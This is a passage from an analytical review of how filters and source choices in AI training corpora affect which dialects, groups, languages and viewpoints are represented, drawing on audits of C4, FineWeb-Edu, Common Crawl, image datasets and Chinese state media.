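The share in RedPajama-v2 is 200 times the share in FineWeb-Edu. RedPajama-v2's developers filtered it only lightly so that others could choose their own filters, while FineWeb-Edu keeps only text that a classifier rates as educational. The RedPajama-v2 figure comes from a sample and could be too high or too low by half.

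Three native speakers of the dialect, all trained in linguistics, then read 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the texts where the tool had given a probability of 50 to 60 per cent, but in only 23 per cent where it had given more than 90 per cent, so the tool was wrong more often at the higher probabilities. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

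This undermines several of the figures. The corpora may contain even less of the dialect than the table suggests, though nobody measured how much the tool misses. Some of the drop from RedPajama-v2 to FineWeb-Edu may come from discarding lists of search terms, as a quality filter should. Dodge and colleagues' 42 per cent could also be inflated, because a page stuffed with popular search terms is likely to include words for sex.

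Grammar provides somewhat better evidence. A second tool detects 17 constructions typical of the dialect, such as "he running" for "he is running". Filtering with C4's word list made all of them rarer and sharply reduced the omission of "is", which had been the most common. Lists of search terms contain little grammar, so they can't easily explain this result. The change also suggests the list may affect some speakers more than others, since the dialect varies with region and class.

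Deas and colleagues tested 16 other filters, including language, toxicity and quality classifiers. Thirteen gave lower scores to texts in African American English than to texts in what the paper calls White Mainstream English. That result is suggestive at best. The dialect tool had selected both sets with at least 80 per cent confidence, but in C4 the native speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of the texts it labelled African American English at that level of confidence. The White Mainstream texts were also about 50 per cent longer, and some filters give longer texts higher scores.

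The researchers also ran the filters on African American English from known sources. Eleven of the 16 filters rated transcripts of real conversations above both hip hop lyrics and tweets. This is mildly reassuring about how the filters treat everyday speech, but such transcripts are rare on the web. The result also doesn't show whether the filters would rate white speakers' conversations even higher.

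Much of the text labelled African American English that remains in C4 also poorly reflects how people speak the dialect. About 12 per cent of these documents overlapped with hip hop lyrics. Among the texts in which the native speakers did find the dialect, they judged 51 per cent unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be by a human. Others came from companies using slang on social media to sell things, or from forum users imitating the dialect. If a curator loosened the filters and doubled the amount of such text, the dialect's share of the corpus would increase, but the model would learn a distorted version of it.

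The native speakers judged that 28.9 per cent of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were inappropriate for a model to produce, and that 24.5 per cent were stereotyped or harmful. These figures are weak evidence because the speakers' agreement was 0.19 on the first question and −0.02 on the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The percentages may therefore depend mainly on who read which text.

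Deas and colleagues want developers to involve speakers of African American Language in choosing sources instead of just adding more text. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. If that is typical, such users need a model that understands their dialect but doesn't necessarily write in it.

### Mentions of women

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) measured how often filters remove text about women and men, using five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl. Software picked out people's names and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people in the database, nearly four-fifths of them men. In the table, "post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans.

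| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on links from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

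C4's word list removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically make women less visible in training data. The quality filters removed far more and had the opposite effect. Women made up 21.5 per cent of the mentions before filtering. C4's word list alone would lower that to 21.2 per cent, while the Reddit-based quality filter alone would raise it to 24.7 per cent. Using both would probably leave women with a larger share of mentions than they have in the raw web.

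Stranisci and Hardmeier reply that harmful text doesn't explain why the quality filters remove mentions of men, because these filters keep most of the sentences that the harm filters flag. This is a fair point about the filters' purpose, but it doesn't change the balance of the resulting corpus.

The share of women also matters less than what the text says about them. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it wasn't among the five most common before filtering. Many of the lost mentions may come from pornography. The audit also covers only people prominent enough to be in Wikidata, so it can't show how the filters treat pages about anyone else.

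Before running these tests, the researchers surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. They found few attempts to deal with such effects, and singled out the makers of Dolma, an open corpus, for checking their toxicity classifier on different dialects.

### Transgender people and Central Americans

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a later study by Stranisci, Hardmeier and three others, reports much larger differences. It tested four pre-training filters and three guardrails, the classifiers that check a finished model's conversations. C4's word list flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences mentioning transgender people, against 48.5 per cent for cisgender people (those who aren't transgender). The figures were 61.4 per cent for women and 47.3 per cent for men.

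The researchers calculated these rates only for 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the three-quarters figure does not apply to all writing about transgender people. Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier audit, which counted all mentions, found that the same list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women, compared with 61.4 per cent among the flagged sentences.

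Considering only flagged sentences can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. The filters flag ten sentences about the first group, eight because of the word list, and 100 about the second, 50 because of the word list. The list accounts for 80 per cent of the flagged sentences about the first group and 50 per cent of those about the second, yet it flags 0.8 per cent of all sentences about the first group and 5 per cent of all sentences about the second.

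According to the published figures, when a filter flags a sentence about a transgender person, the cause is more often a word on a mainly sexual list. All three guardrails also flagged sentences about transgender people in this set more often than those about cisgender people. The guardrails may be biased, or more of the sentences about transgender people may be pornographic. A list of slurs, however, flagged 3.5 per cent of the sentences about transgender people and 5.7 per cent of those about cisgender people.

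The rates for Central America vary widely between filters. C4's list flagged 99.3 per cent of the sentences, and two of the guardrails flagged 95.9 and 98.7 per cent. Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged 8.1 per cent, and HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, flagged 0.4 per cent. The paper doesn't give the number of sentences, but the slur list's rate of 0.2 per cent implies at least 400, since one flagged sentence out of fewer than 400 would round to a higher figure.

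Many of the sentences may come from a few pornographic websites that repeat a national label, perhaps "Mexican", since the United Nations scheme that the study uses counts Mexico as part of Central America. This is a more likely explanation for the near-total flagging than prejudice against Central Americans, because the word list isn't about nationality. The statistical test treats each sentence as independent, so 400 near-copies from one website would look like overwhelming evidence. If this explanation is right, the crawl misrepresents Central Americans even before it is filtered.

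Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and said which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence that the systems flagged but the students would have kept seems to come from a review and praises the character of an African American drag queen.

These percentages aren't the filters' error rates in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which made clear cases scarcer. The students agreed 85 per cent of the time, but because both nearly always chose to keep a sentence, they would have agreed about 72 per cent of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.46. Some cases were hard to judge. An advertisement for webcam performers was marked for removal because it treated sex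 workers as commodities, while one for call girls in Hyderabad was marked to keep because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented.

### Images

Filters for image collections often check whether a picture matches its caption. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, audited this method on DataComp's CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns the image and the caption into lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, and the filter calculates

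similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It keeps the 30 per cent of pairs with the highest similarity. The developers of LAION-5B used the same approach.

CLIP can only recognise that a caption matches an image if it has learned to connect the words with what the image shows. Suppose it was trained on thousands of pictures of white wedding dresses and very few of Nigerian wedding outfits. An accurate caption for a Nigerian wedding photograph may then get a low score, and the filter will discard the pair as a mismatch. A model trained on the remaining images will learn even less about Nigerian weddings.

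The audit found that the filter removed data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women, younger men and non-Western countries at higher rates. Some of these groups were already scarce in the collection, and Hong and colleagues call their further loss "exclusion amplification". As a hypothetical example, if a group supplies 2 per cent of the images and the filter keeps 20 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest, the group's share falls to 1.3 per cent. The audit also found that large numbers of images from pornographic websites passed both this filter and an earlier one for sexual content.

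The researchers had to infer who was in an image from captions and from software that guesses traits such as age and gender. Such guesses can be wrong more often for some groups than others, which makes the comparison less certain.

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a similar problem at OpenAI, which filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022. OpenAI set strict thresholds because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

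To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, while the second produced almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had made "woman" 14 per cent less frequent and "man" 6 per cent less. It suggested two possible causes: the web may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased.

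OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more influence. In its example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting each dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each image the weight

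w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the filter has made images like it four times rarer, so the image gets four times the weight in training. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier because a strong one might have learned the filter's own rule. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1 per cent of their original values, and the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown bias.

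Reweighting restores the number of women in the training data but not the particular images that the filter deleted. If a strict filter removes every photograph of breastfeeding, reweighting can only give more weight to other images of women, such as women in offices. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that making the filters for sexual content less selective enlarged the training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

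### When the removed text is abuse

Some groups attract more abuse and pornography than others, so even a perfect filter would remove a larger share of the text about them. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of harmful documents and wrongly removes 1 per cent of harmless ones, whichever group they are about. If 2 per cent of the documents about one group are harmful and 20 per cent of those about another, the filter removes 2.8 per cent of the first set and 18.8 per cent of the second. It removes text about the second group at nearly seven times the rate, even though it is equally likely to remove a harmless document about either group.

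Comparing removal rates therefore can't show that a filter is unfair. That requires comparing the chance that the filter removes a harmless document from each group, which none of these audits measures. Dodge and colleagues' hand-checked sample comes closest, but it gives the share of removed documents that were inoffensive, which also depends on how common harmful documents were before filtering.

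There are still reasons to expect filters to make more mistakes about some groups than others. A list of sexual words will catch harmless writing about sexual orientation more often than harmless writing about gardening. Some speakers use a slur among themselves as a friendly term, and a word list can't account for who is speaking. *ModelCitizens* found that outsiders tend to judge text about some groups more harshly than members do, and a classifier trained on outsiders' labels would probably do the same.

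An auditor could settle the question by having members of each group label a random sample of documents about their group, including documents the filter kept, and then comparing the filter's errors across groups. The dialect audits would need the same method, with speakers instead of software deciding which texts are in the dialect.

Removing real abuse from training data also hurts the targets of that abuse. Longpre and colleagues' filtered models were worse at recognising toxic text, and the targets are the people who most need a moderator to recognise it.

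### Does removal change how models behave?

OpenAI's two GLIDE models are the clearest evidence that it does, because they differed only in their training data. The evidence for language models is less direct.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that methods for making a language model's output less toxic also made the model less useful when the prompt was in African American English or mentioned a minority identity. Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the datasets behind the methods, in which such language happens to coincide with toxic labels, so the software learns to avoid the language as well as the toxicity. A toxicity filter trained on similar data could wrongly remove such language from a corpus. But their experiments detoxified models, so they don't show how much harm filtering a corpus would do.

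Dodge and colleagues predict that models trained on C4 will perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but they didn't test this by training models on data filtered with and without the word list. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effect on models to future work.

The experiments on dangerous knowledge give some reason to doubt that a word list could make a model ignorant of a subject like same-sex marriage. O'Brien and colleagues had to remove nearly all the text on a subject to keep a model from learning it, and Rathi and Radford found that even a few more mistakes by an accurate classifier made filtering much less effective. If a list removes a third of the harmless pages on a subject that millions of pages discuss, a large model will probably still learn about it. It is far more likely to miss a dialect that makes up 0.0009 per cent of a corpus. Removal can also change a model's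 associations without affecting its knowledge, as GLIDE's images of executives showed.

Sometimes the change is for the better, as when Trhlik and colleagues made their models less inclined to stereotypes by deleting toxic sentences.

Text that stays in the corpus can cause bias as well. Dodge and colleagues tested a model trained partly on C4 by asking it, for example, which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Across 294,000 questions about 15 ethnicities, "Jewish" was among the ethnicities the model favoured most and "Arab" among those it favoured least. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 per cent for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the New York Times and absent in those from Al Jazeera. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation, and they didn't test whether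 changing the text would change the model's answers.

### Is this epistemic injustice?

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term for wrongs done to people as knowers. *Equity Bias* (2026) summarises the two kinds she described. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice makes a listener give a speaker too little credibility, as when a jury disbelieves a witness because he is Black. Hermeneutical injustice happens when a society lacks the shared concepts people need to make sense of their experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, for instance, a woman harassed at work could struggle to explain what was wrong, even to herself.

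Filtering by a word list doesn't fit the first definition well, because it doesn't involve judging whether a writer is telling the truth. The filter removes any document that contains a listed word, whether it is a bishop's sermon or a sex worker's diary. Fricker's concept also requires prejudice, so an innocent mistake doesn't count. The curators who first borrowed a list from a search engine may not have thought about whom it would affect. Those who adopted the list after Dodge and colleagues published their audit have less of an excuse.

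Quality filters come closer to testimonial injustice, because they rank writing by how closely it resembles approved sources and so treat some people's way of writing as less worth learning from. Fricker also describes a form that occurs in advance, when prejudice stops others from asking certain people for their views. A student whose rural school newspaper scores poorly is in a somewhat similar position, although the low score may reflect her subject more than who she is.

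The concept also applies more naturally to text by a group than to text about it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* counts sentences that mention transgender people, but other people may have written most of them. Deleting a journalist's article about a transgender actor may make her less visible, but it doesn't discount anything she has said. The study's other term, "epistemic erasure", describes this better. The dialect, newspaper and website audits are about authors, so they are more relevant to the injustice Fricker described.

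Filtering could contribute to hermeneutical injustice by leaving a model without the concepts it needs, which *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) calls "generative hermeneutical ignorance". If filters removed most of the writing in which transgender people explain their own vocabulary, a chatbot might misunderstand a teenager who used it. The teenager and her friends would still have the words, so the gap would be in the model and not yet in society. It could spread if people came to rely on chatbots to explain such vocabulary, which *Equity Bias* considers a danger as these systems take over the role of search engines. The audits haven't shown that filtering causes such gaps.

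## Whose judgement sets the sources and the quality standard?

Before a filter runs, people have settled much of what a corpus can contain, though hardly any of them set out to decide what AI models learn. Common Crawl's staff choose which pages to collect, a French university keeps a list of websites to avoid, and users of Reddit and Wikipedia supply the examples of good writing. A few researchers then write the instructions for grading everything else.

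### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Gil Elbaz, who had worked at Google, founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only large search companies had. Baack interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer when it had three employees. They cared about quality but judged it mostly by statistics, above all by a website's harmonic centrality,

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), summed over all other websites y

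where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from site y to site x. The higher a site's score, the more of its pages Common Crawl collects.

Suppose three local charities link to the nurse's clinic, and twenty other sites link to each charity. Ignoring more distant sites, the clinic scores 33, with 1 point from each charity and half a point from each of the sixty other sites. If a newspaper with links from 5,000 sites then links to the clinic, the score rises by about 2,500, although the clinic's leaflet on condoms is no better.

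The engineer preferred this measure because spammers find it harder to exploit than the alternatives. Spam is also the only thing staff act against by hand. He told Baack that if he had more time, he would work on language and regional diversity first.

The method used to locate web pages seems to matter a lot. In its own statistics, Common Crawl sorts pages by region using the ending of the web address, so ".de" counts as Europe. This method can't place ".com" or ".net" addresses, which most American companies use.

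| Share of pages | .com and .net | Europe | Asia | South America | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 61.3% | 22.8% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 2013 | 76.4% | 6.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 2015 | 76.5% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2017 | 60.8% | 21.5% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 2026 | 45.0% | 29.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 0.6% |

Common Crawl's coverage of the European web fell by three-quarters in 2013 and recovered by 2017, though the web itself can't have changed that much. Between those years, Common Crawl found new pages mainly through lists donated by other organisations, notably a search engine startup called blekko. An engineer who joined in 2016 replaced the lists with automatic discovery. These dates match the dip so closely that the lists probably explain most of it, though the statistics alone can't prove this.

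Common Crawl now invites donated lists again, this time to make the archive more varied. Its director, Skrenta (2026), writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the data should represent the open web's "Language, Community, and Culture". Burchell, a researcher there, describes a donation of 30,000 Arabic websites from a research institute in Qatar. Ten native speakers each rated 3,000 sites, and GPT-4o rated them too. Burchell dropped sites the speakers had marked as low quality or for discarding (the latter included pornographic and hateful sites), sites GPT-4o had rejected, and sites that no longer seemed to be in Arabic. That left 18,200 sites.

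GPT-4o's judgements mostly matched the raters' for the best and worst sites, but it rejected 28.9 per cent of the sites they called medium quality and only 23.4 per cent of those they called low. So some decent Arabic sites lost their place on the list because an American model rejected them. The institute had also taken the sites from old Common Crawl archives. The crawler should find more pages by following links from the listed sites, but it will still miss any community that none of them links to.

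### Who writes online, and in which languages

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a huge corpus isn't necessarily diverse, because some people are left out at every stage. People in poor countries and older people have less access to the internet. Among those online, some groups write far more than others on the sites that curators favour. In surveys that the paper cites, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29, while women made up at most 15 per cent of Wikipedia's editors. Harassment pushes some people off the big platforms and onto small blogs and forums, which fewer sites link to. Filters then remove some of what they write there. Bender and colleagues conclude that models trained on the remaining text will present dominant views as the default.

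The conclusion is less certain than the steps leading to it, because we can't infer what people write from who they are, and billions of pages contain almost every opinion somewhere. The surveys are also at least a decade old. But the argument does refute the idea that size alone makes a corpus representative.

A dataset's mix of languages is easier to measure than its mix of opinions. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) report in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* that English has 18 per cent of the world's speakers but accounts for 42 per cent of Common Crawl's pages and 57 per cent of the volume of language-labelled datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets. Part of the excess in Common Crawl arises because its computers are in the United States, so a site that offers several languages may send them its English version.

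However, language is an imperfect guide to whose writing a corpus contains. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that Czech makes up 1.15 per cent of Common Crawl and Tagalog 0.010 per cent, although Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers and Czech only about 10 million. It attributes this to the Philippine internet being mostly in English. A Filipino's blog post may well be in the corpus, but counted as English.

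Developers add to the imbalance. More than half of Common Crawl's pages are in languages other than English, but Reflection trained Beam on seven tokens of English web text for every token of web text in all other languages combined. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) suggests that such choices are common. It counted the languages in 100,000 passages generated by each of the widely used open models it tested, assuming that a model's random output mirrors its training data. By that estimate, the models' training data has a much larger share of English than Common Crawl does.

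Models are also more accurate about some countries than others. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes one test in which models made more mistakes about economic data for poorer countries, and another in which they recalled events in the United States better than events in France or Brazil. The paper gives thin coverage in the training data as a likely cause. That is plausible, but the tests compared results across countries without varying how much text about each country the models were trained on.

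### A blocklist made for schools

Most developers in Baack's review of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 reused someone else's filtered version of Common Crawl instead of filtering it themselves. Those versions often contain reused parts too.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, for example, filtered adult content from its RefinedWeb corpus by web address. Its developers wanted to avoid word lists and classifiers that might affect minorities most. They took 4.6 million addresses from a list that the University of Toulouse maintains mainly to help schools control what pupils see. They also scored other addresses by the keywords in them.

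If the list wrongly includes the nurse's clinic, a teacher at a school that uses it can unblock the site that afternoon, and pupils can look at it at home. A curator who copies the list removes the site from the training data of every model trained on the corpus. The keyword score could also exclude the site if its address contains the word "sex". Baack points out that RefinedWeb's developers didn't discuss possible biases in the Toulouse list, and that curators of popular corpora haven't updated their filters in response to criticism.

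### Which texts count as good

Like OpenAI with GPT-3, curators have mostly taken their examples of good writing from Wikipedia, books and Reddit. Meta used Wikipedia for its first LLaMA model, and Google used Wikipedia and books for PaLM. The Pile's curators chose web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. DCLM's curators chose answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and OpenHermes, a set of instructions and answers written mostly by OpenAI's GPT-4. Several of these standards therefore reflect the taste of Reddit's users, and DCLM's also reflects the style of GPT-4.

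Three upvotes is a low bar, and the people who voted were presumably judging whether a link was interesting, not whether it was well written. The Pile's curators say they set their threshold for similarity to the upvoted pages to "filter our subset of CC to the size we needed". Whether a page was kept therefore depended partly on how much text they wanted.

Choosing the examples gives curators less control than they might expect. Nait Saada and colleagues split one set of good examples into ten groups according to how highly a classifier trained on that set scored them. As they used the classifier to filter training data more strictly, the resulting models got better at predicting the top-scoring examples and much worse at predicting the bottom-scoring ones. In effect, examples that resemble ordinary web pages have little influence on what the filter keeps. A curator who includes a hundred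 chatty essays among a thousand formal ones may get almost the same filter as if they had left the hundred out.

Nait Saada and colleagues think this is usually helpful, because the examples that resemble the raw web tend to be worse. They also tested whether training on pages of higher "quality" in this sense makes a model better at predicting poor pages too, as one would expect if it learns the language faster from better pages. It did when they created the poor pages by scrambling words, but not consistently when a classifier had ranked the pages, which suggests that the classifier was mostly picking up style or subject.

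### How software learns what is educational

FineWeb-Edu uses a different kind of standard, educational value. Its developers at Hugging Face wrote a prompt asking Llama 3 to give each page up to five points. The points depend largely on how useful the page would be in a school, and the fifth is for pages perfectly suited to teaching children. The developers then trained a small model with 110 million parameters to copy Llama's ratings, used it to score all of FineWeb, and kept pages that got at least 3. The small model takes in at most 512 tokens, or about half of the nurse's leaflet.

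Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much presentation affects a page's quality score. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping the information and changing only the format. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 per cent of the documents went from rejected to accepted. That is a large change for a filter that normally discards more than nine-tenths of FineWeb. With two similar classifiers, 5 per cent and just over 7 per cent of the documents went from rejected to accepted. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

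Some of the increase may be deserved. A model that tidies a page will probably cut the advertising and put the main point first, and a teacher might prefer the result. The model may also have added or lost facts, despite its instructions. Still, someone who knows a lot about beekeeping but rambles is at a disadvantage against someone who knows less but writes like an encyclopaedia. The same weakness would help a propagandist who knows the format.

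The researchers then had three master's students rate each of 100 pages using the same prompt. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1's, which shows that the small classifier isn't the only source of error. The gap may differ for pages in general, because the researchers had picked those whose scores rose most when the text was rewritten. FineWeb-Edu's standard for educational text is a few Hugging Face employees' idea of a good school text. Meta's model applied that idea, and a much smaller model was trained to reproduce its scores. The result can move further from the employees' idea at each step.

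### Whose knowledge do the benchmarks test?

Developers can reply that these standards work. FineWeb-Edu's developers reported that training on their selection instead of FineWeb raised a model's score from 46 to 57 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 33 to 37 per cent on MMLU, a broader exam. Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtering can work better than having more of the "good" text. They used a classifier to build a large collection of high-quality pages, which then served as the standard for a second, stricter selection. A model trained on the second selection scored 53.8 per cent, against 50.1 per cent for one trained on the collection itself.

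This defence is serious because a model that answers science questions correctly is more useful in both Lagos and London, and most of the text these filters discard is rubbish in any language.

But the tests and the filters favour the same sort of text. FineWeb-Edu's prompt specifies pages that would help in school, and ARC consists of school exam questions. Nait Saada and colleagues tried several sets of examples as the standard of quality, and scores on the easier half of ARC improved most when that half was itself the standard. They conclude that such filters only align a corpus better with the tests. So the defence holds only to the extent that the tests measure what the model's users need.

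In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 factual questions. Colombia is the subject of 128 questions, but 117 of those ask when a particular town was founded, and the researchers traced them to a single contributor. Without Colombia, only 5.4 per cent of the questions concern the Global South. They also cite an analysis of a multilingual version of MMLU, in which 84.9 per cent of the geography questions focused on North America or Europe. Models ranked differently when only culturally sensitive questions were counted.

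The paper's own scores contradict its claim that every SimpleQA question requires English-language archives to verify. It gives every question 1 out of 2 on this point, which its scale defines as "Primarily English; alternatives exist". Colombian town records, for example, are presumably in Spanish.

Human votes are similarly skewed. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for one. Zahra and colleagues report that English makes up 76.3 per cent of the conversations there, while English speakers make up an estimated 25.9 per cent of internet users. Tests in other languages are becoming more common, but unevenly across regions. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) counts 62 languages of sub-Saharan Africa with at least one evaluation dataset, more than for any other region, but only two of Oceania's more than 1,400 languages.

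If nobody tests a model on Samoan land customs, a filter can discard every page about them without lowering the model's test scores. This is an inference from what the tests contain. Confirming it would require choosing one filter by its results on the usual tests and another by its results on tests from other places, then comparing models trained on the data each filter keeps.

### What curators say they value

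Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, read 114 publications that introduced datasets for computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. They concluded that the field values efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over openness about the curator's own position, and work on models over work on data. The study covers images, mostly labelled ones, and what researchers write in a paper may differ from what they believe. But the pattern fits language corpora fairly well, since Stranisci and Hardmeier found few attempts to address filters' effects on particular groups.

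Interviews suggest that practical pressures matter at least as much as beliefs. *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2023), based on interviews with dataset creators, describes people who are short of resources, rely on shortcuts to judge quality and aren't sure who is accountable for the result. Curators also feel bound by what others have done. Those at BigScience, an international project to build an open alternative to the big companies' models, wanted to do things differently but still added filtered Common Crawl data, because leaving it out "would constitute too much of a departure and risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models.

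Many of the people who handle data have little say in its sources or quality standard, and generally apply a standard that someone else has written. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, of whom 120 had labelled data and 52 had cleaned it. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, while the national average is $540. The respondents came from a data workers' collective and may not be typical, and many of their tasks probably concerned post-training or content moderation.

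### State media in the corpus

An institution can also get a viewpoint into a corpus by publishing enough text that expresses it, even if no curator favours it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens with Chinese state media in *State media control influences large language models*. They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They then searched for long runs of matching text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl.

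About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 per cent matched. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text. Blocking those known sites by address would leave nearly nine-tenths of the material in place. Harm filters probably wouldn't remove it either, since official prose is polite, and its formal style might even help it pass a quality filter.

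To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model whose training data included little Chinese, and trained it separately on scripted articles, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random selection of other Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. The original model's answer to whether China is an autocracy was yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, its answer was that China was a democracy.

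This experiment is the best evidence here that a source of text can change a model's political answers, because the researchers controlled what each model trained on. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in practice, because the model trained on the scripted articles all together after its main training. In an ordinary corpus, those articles would be scattered among billions of other pages.

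The evidence about commercial models is indirect, because their developers don't disclose the training data. When given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed it 3 to 10 per cent of the time, so they had very probably trained on such text. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, with the language hidden. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions that weren't about China. The result was similar when a language model judged answers to questions from real users.

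Among 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of their main language's speakers, models tended to describe the governments of those with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues report that newer models show the same patterns.

These differences could also have causes other than state media. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, and companies may train their assistants differently in each language. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive alone and rely on the combined evidence. There is a strong case that state media reaches commercial models and that training on it can shift a model's answers, but how much of the gap between languages it explains is still unknown.

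State media's influence on models may grow, because newspapers such as the New York Times block Common Crawl's crawler and many others charge readers, while state outlets often have public money and a strong incentive to stay free. Curators could try to remove state-scripted text, but they would need a rule for what counts. Waight and colleagues found signs that official vaccination schedules also influence models' answers, and these are as coordinated and freely available as the articles about Xi Jinping.

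## Can a dataset be neutral, and who should decide what goes in?

Reddit's users, a French university and a few employees of Hugging Face have ended up with a lot of influence over what models learn. People who are dissatisfied with this tend to want curators to do one of four things: filter as little as possible, hold text to a standard of neutrality or truth, represent people in proportion to their numbers, or state their own point of view and leave room for curators with other views.

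### Filtering as little as possible

One argument for light filtering is that a curator's decisions are hard to see and to undo. They affect everyone who uses any model trained on the corpus, whereas a developer can revise post-training without starting again, and can give a hospital and a crime novelist different settings. Another is that a model needs to know about a bad idea to argue against it. A model that had never trained on Holocaust denial would be little use to a teenager who had just come across it in a video. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made their models worse at recognising it, which fits this view.

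A curator who removes nothing from a web crawl still accepts a mixture shaped by other people's choices. Common Crawl favours well-linked sites, some groups write far more online than others, and a well-funded government can publish large amounts of text.

Leaving values to post-training doesn't make the decision more democratic either. A company's staff write the instructions for post-training, and users can choose different values only if the company offers them the choice.

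Almost everyone would remove something. Abuse images have to be removed, and O'Brien and colleagues' work suggests that instructions for making pathogens should be too, at least from the training data of models that anyone can download. The more defensible version of this position would let curators delete duplicates, spam, illegal material and a short list of dangerous facts, but never a document for the opinion it expresses. That seems a good rule, though it gives no guidance on quality filters, which remove far more text and often judge it by style.

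### Neutrality and truth

There is a strong case that truth doesn't depend on viewpoint. The Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon, whatever a person's perspective, and a curator who treats accuracy as just another perspective has no grounds for preferring a correct chemistry textbook to a wrong one.

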